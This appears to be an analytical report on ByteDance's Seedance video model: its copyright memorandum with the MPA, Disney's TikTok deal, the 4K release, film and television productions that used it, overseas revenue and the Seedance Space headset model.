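The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding, which they described as a shared framework for keeping strong guardrails on Seedance and the image generator Seedream. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), it covers the models as offered by TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". Neither side has disclosed the memorandum's wording, which determines whether it is a binding contract or only a record of what the parties intend.

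Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, was much friendlier than in February, and described several months of "constructive engagement with ByteDance to implement meaningful guardrails". John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, said that responsible innovation "goes hand in hand with meaningful protections for rightsholders". Both said the work would continue. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the MPA says on its website that ByteDance took its feedback and added new guardrails.

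The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* noted that neither side had explained what the guardrails are. Outsiders therefore cannot assess them, and ByteDance could loosen them without anyone noticing. The two sides also didn't say how well a filter has to work, who checks it, or what happens if it fails.

The list of services does not name BytePlus or Volcano Engine, which sell the API, though "among others" may well include them. If it doesn't, someone whose prompt CapCut blocks could try it through a reseller.

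The Next Web wrote that Hollywood negotiated because a lawsuit against a company that US courts could not easily reach had uncertain prospects. That explanation was stronger in February than in August, by which time a judge had let the studios' case against MiniMax go ahead and ByteDance was selling Seedance to Americans. The ruling probably gave ByteDance a reason to negotiate too.

The Los Angeles Times called the agreement the MPA's "first AI truce" in a headline listed by Piracy Monitor. Disney had made its own deal with OpenAI eight months earlier, so this was not Hollywood's first agreement with an AI company.

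### Outputs, training and likeness after the agreement

The agreement mainly addresses Seedance's outputs. The MPA had good reason to test the filters before signing, so its approval is better evidence that they work than ByteDance's assurances. That approval is not quite independent, though, because the MPA also wanted a success to show its members and other AI companies. The research on Seedance 2.5 that Deadline reported in August supports the MPA's view.

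The MPA negotiated for its own members. Other rights holders, such as the Japanese owners of Ultraman, would benefit from a filter that blocks famous characters in general. But if ByteDance works from a list supplied by the studios, Ultraman may not be on it.

None of the agreement's published terms cover model training. The Next Web noted that the agreement is not a licence, so the studios are "not obviously being paid" for what the models may already have learned from their work.

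The studios also have not announced that they gave up any claims. US law generally gives a copyright owner three years to sue, so unless the unpublished terms include a waiver, a studio could still sue over the February clips until early 2029. For a studio lawyer deciding whether to approve Seedance, the agreement reduces the risk of accidentally generating someone else's character, but not the uncertainty about how ByteDance trained the model.

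The agreement does not seem to cover actors' likenesses. Rivkin and Rogovin spoke about copyright and intellectual property in their statements, but neither mentioned actors' faces or voices. In February a SAG-AFTRA spokesperson had said that Seedance disregarded "basic principles of consent", according to TheWrap. The studios could not have settled that complaint on the performers' behalf, and the union does not appear to have responded publicly to the August agreement. Actors still depend on CapCut's block on real faces, introduced in the spring, and on the identity checks for business customers.

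### Disney's deal with TikTok

Also in August, Disney and TikTok announced a deal under which TikTok will give its creators access to assets from hundreds of Disney films and series, including Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars titles, according to The Walt Disney Company's *New Collaboration Puts Fan Creativity Front and Center*. The deal is not a Seedance licence. Videos by creators who opt in will appear on TikTok and in Verts, a feed of short vertical videos in the Disney+ app. The companies planned to start with a US pilot "in the coming months". PPC Land reported that they did not disclose financial terms or a launch date.

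The announcement does not mention Seedance or generative AI. It describes creators using "memorable scenes and moments" from existing films and shows, as fans already do when they edit clips into tributes. Permission to put a clip of Grogu in a TikTok video doesn't imply permission to give the clip to Seedance as a reference, let alone for ByteDance to train on it. Under the published terms, Disney has licensed nothing to Seedance, though the detailed rules for creators may cover AI editing.

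Marketing Dive noted that the deal followed the collapse of Disney's agreement with OpenAI. Disney has kept that agreement's plan to show fans' videos on Disney+ but left out the video generator.

### 4K video

Volcano Engine began offering a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors on 22 October and opened it to all API customers on 16 November. The previous maximum was 1080p, which has a quarter as many pixels. ByteDance bases its token count on the number of pixels, so a minute of 4K video would cost about $136 if the price per token stayed the same.

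Volcano Engine said it had trained the new version to get finer facial expressions and subtle movements right and to preserve small text from reference material, according to EconoTimes. Several testers praised the new version to 程. The effects company 神力视界 (Shenli Shijie), which is making a film called *化龙祭*, said it followed the director's storyboards much better than the previous version. Tomorrow Film found faces more consistent from shot to shot. Another tester, Resin, said its quality and price had revived films that had stalled because their effects cost too much.

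These opinions come from customers whom ByteDance selected, and they appeared in a highly promotional article. ByteDance also showed a 4K advertisement in more than 20 Chinese cinemas. That is some evidence that the picture quality is good enough for a large screen, at least in shots the company picked.

### Fire, snow and a seal on Chinese television

The best evidence of professional use comes from two Chinese series. On the day ByteDance released 4K to everyone, crew members explained on a livestream how they had made particular shots.

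*早春晴朗* (roughly "A Clear Early Spring") is a romance set in a city. About 30 percent of its post-production used AI, and Seedance generated 918 shots with a total length of 46 minutes:

46 × 60 ÷ 918 ≈ 3 seconds per shot

At that length, the 30-second limit hardly matters. Many of the shots add something behind or around the actors, such as a view through a car window. For a bonfire on a beach, the crew lit the actors as if the fire were there and added generated flames later, because the schedule was too tight for a real fire.

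A mudslide was harder, because filming one would have been dangerous and rocks, water and mud moving together are difficult to create with conventional effects. The team tried Seedance 2.0, kept a conventional version in reserve, and used the generated one. Lu Beike, the visual director of the series *Three-Body*, said on the livestream that an ordinary series would not have had the budget for the scene.

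The other series, *小城良方* (roughly "A Small-Town Remedy"), has a seal lying on a bed. Quan Hongkun, chief executive of 神力视界, said that making a digital animal by conventional methods takes more than ten stages and about six months, so a normal series would be unlikely to attempt one. With Seedance 2.5 the team needed two or three stages, though it still had to design the seal and find footage of real animals moving. The crew also added generated snow to a wide shot because too little had fallen on the day of filming.

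Lu also said that producers used to commit their effects money early but now try to hold some back until late in the production, because a better model may come out within a month or so.

The speakers gave their names and talked about specific shots in series that anyone can watch, so their accounts are much more useful than a list of partners. But they also do business with ByteDance. Quan's company was one of the 4K testers, and Lu is directing an immersive *Three-Body* project for ByteDance's new headset, according to Lignel (2026), in *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*.

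Most of the examples also avoid the hardest problem in the Seedance tests, which was keeping human characters consistent through long scenes with dialogue. Fire and snow need less consistency, since few viewers would notice if a flame changed shape between shots.

### Jon Erwin's river and Tom Tykwer's school

Jon Erwin's *Young Washington* opened in July and stayed high on the North American box-office chart for several weeks, according to 程. The film was almost ready for delivery when Seedance 2.0 came out. Erwin reopened it and remade many of the visual effects in the last two weeks.

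For a scene on a dangerous river, Erwin's crew dug a pit in Ireland and filmed the actors in it, and Seedance generated the river, the spray and the surroundings. The usual approach would have been to build a complicated set on the water somewhere cold. Each version took about eight minutes, while this kind of effect can otherwise take months. Erwin also described sending footage from the set to the model about 30 seconds after the camera stops. The director can then see roughly what the finished shot will look like while the actors are still there, and the actors can adjust to the generated surroundings.

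If this account is right, filmmakers used Seedance on an American cinema release before the MPA signed any agreement. Erwin also talks openly about its use, quite unlike the "wink and a nod" that Joel Kuwahara described. However, the account doesn't include the number of Seedance shots in the finished film, and it comes from the same promotional article as the testers' praise.

The German director Tom Tykwer, who made *Run Lola Run*, is trying a more ambitious experiment. *火山高校* (roughly "Volcano School") is a film of 10 to 12 minutes in a single take. The team filmed actors in a real school, and Seedance 2.5 then replaced the colours, costumes and rooms and added an erupting volcano. It also turned fewer than ten actors into several hundred students. In one shot, three actors sang and gestured close to the camera, and the model turned them into about 20 people with different movements and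 expressions.

A single take has no cuts to hide mistakes. Seedance generates at most 30 seconds at a time, so the film needs at least 20 to 24 passes joined invisibly. If the camera leaves one side of a room and returns a minute later, the generated furniture has to be where it was. The real footage helps by supplying the camera's path and the actors' timing, but it contains no volcano and only a few of the students. The team decided after tests that Seedance could do this, but audiences can't yet see the film to judge for themselves.

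Tykwer insisted on real actors because he thinks unexpected moments between people move an audience most. Even so, a production using his method can need far fewer background performers.

### Finished productions and announcements

ByteDance's publicity puts finished work beside plans and tests. The projects reported between July and December were at very different stages:

| Project | Use of Seedance | Stage |
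| --- | --- | --- |
| *早春晴朗* | 918 shots | Shown to the public |
| *小城良方* | A seal, snow scenes | Shown to the public |
| *Young Washington* | Effects, including a river | In US cinemas from July |
| *火山高校* | Rebuilding a single filmed take | Experiment |
| *化龙祭* | 4K tests during production | In production |
| *红色密码* and *峨眉* | Live action mixed with generated footage | Announced on 18 October |

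(EconoTimes also reported that about 20 other works were in 4K trials, and that a satellite TV channel might show one of them as early as November.)

The two projects in the last row, "Red Code" and "Emei", come from China's state broadcaster. They are the first in a scheme that Volcano Engine announced on 27 September at the Pingyao film festival, which offers film and television projects computing credits, publicity and technical help worth up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) each. The Los Angeles Times had reported in July that ByteDance was in private talks about financing AI films, and this scheme is a public version with a stated limit per project. An American studio worried about how using Seedance would look in Washington would probably not welcome the state broadcaster as the scheme's first partner.

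It is unclear how far Jason Zada's *Terrarium*, Rupert Wainwright's *Sebastian* and SEEN's animated film *The Furious Five* have progressed since the spring and early summer. 程 used Erwin and Tykwer as the main examples when arguing for Seedance in Western film-making, which would be slightly odd if one of the earlier projects had been finished.

### Revenue from abroad

In early November the Chinese outlet 智能涌现 reported that half of Seedance's revenue came from outside China. A person close to Volcano Engine told the outlet that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months, according to 凤凰网科技's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). ByteDance has not published Seedance accounts that would confirm either figure.

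The two claims could both be true. If overseas revenue now equals Chinese revenue and has grown fivefold since May, it would have made up about 17 percent of the total in May if Chinese revenue has stayed flat since then, and more if Chinese revenue has grown. Fast overseas growth would not be surprising, since ByteDance had opened the API worldwide only in mid-April.

凤凰网科技 credited much of the growth to the MPA agreement and the Disney deal with TikTok, but Seedance's availability in the United States and many other countries is a more likely cause. Both deals came in August, about halfway through the six months, and the published terms of the Disney deal do not concern Seedance. The MPA agreement may have reassured some cautious customers.

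The figures also don't show how much of the money comes from film. Overseas customers include advertisers, app users and companies that resell access. In China, Tencent was reportedly one of the three largest customers, and more than a quarter of customers were businesses outside the internet industry, such as manufacturers and retailers.

### A headset model and rumours of Seedance 3.0

On 30 November the filmmaker Junie Lau wrote on X that ByteDance would release Seedance 3.0 in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) added that ByteDance had not announced a date or any features. *博主透露字节Seedance 3.0预计2026年12月底推出* (2026), which 金融界 labelled as AI-generated, carried the same news. Both articles drew on a report of Lau's post by the Chinese technology site CNMO, so they do not independently confirm the date.

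ByteDance launched another model, Seedance Space, on 2 December. The Seed team built it on Seedance 2.5, and it generates 180-degree video with a separate image for each eye so that the viewer perceives depth. It works with the PICO Space Pro, a headset from ByteDance's PICO unit that costs 13,499 yuan (about $2,000) and is on sale only in China. Presenters at the launch said that a 20-minute immersive film would cost a fifteenth as much as one made with conventional shooting and computer graphics, but gave no breakdown.

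One feature of the consumer app resembles what the studios and actors objected to in February. Lignel reported that it converts classic films into immersive versions in one step and lets users appear in a scene with the film's stars. PICO has not explained how it licenses this. Converting a protected film would normally need the copyright owner's permission, and the stars may have rights over the use of their faces. The feature may be limited to films that PICO has cleared or that are out of copyright. The MPA and ByteDance did not name PICO in their August list of services, though the list's "among others" could include it. The headset is due to go on sale outside China in 2027.
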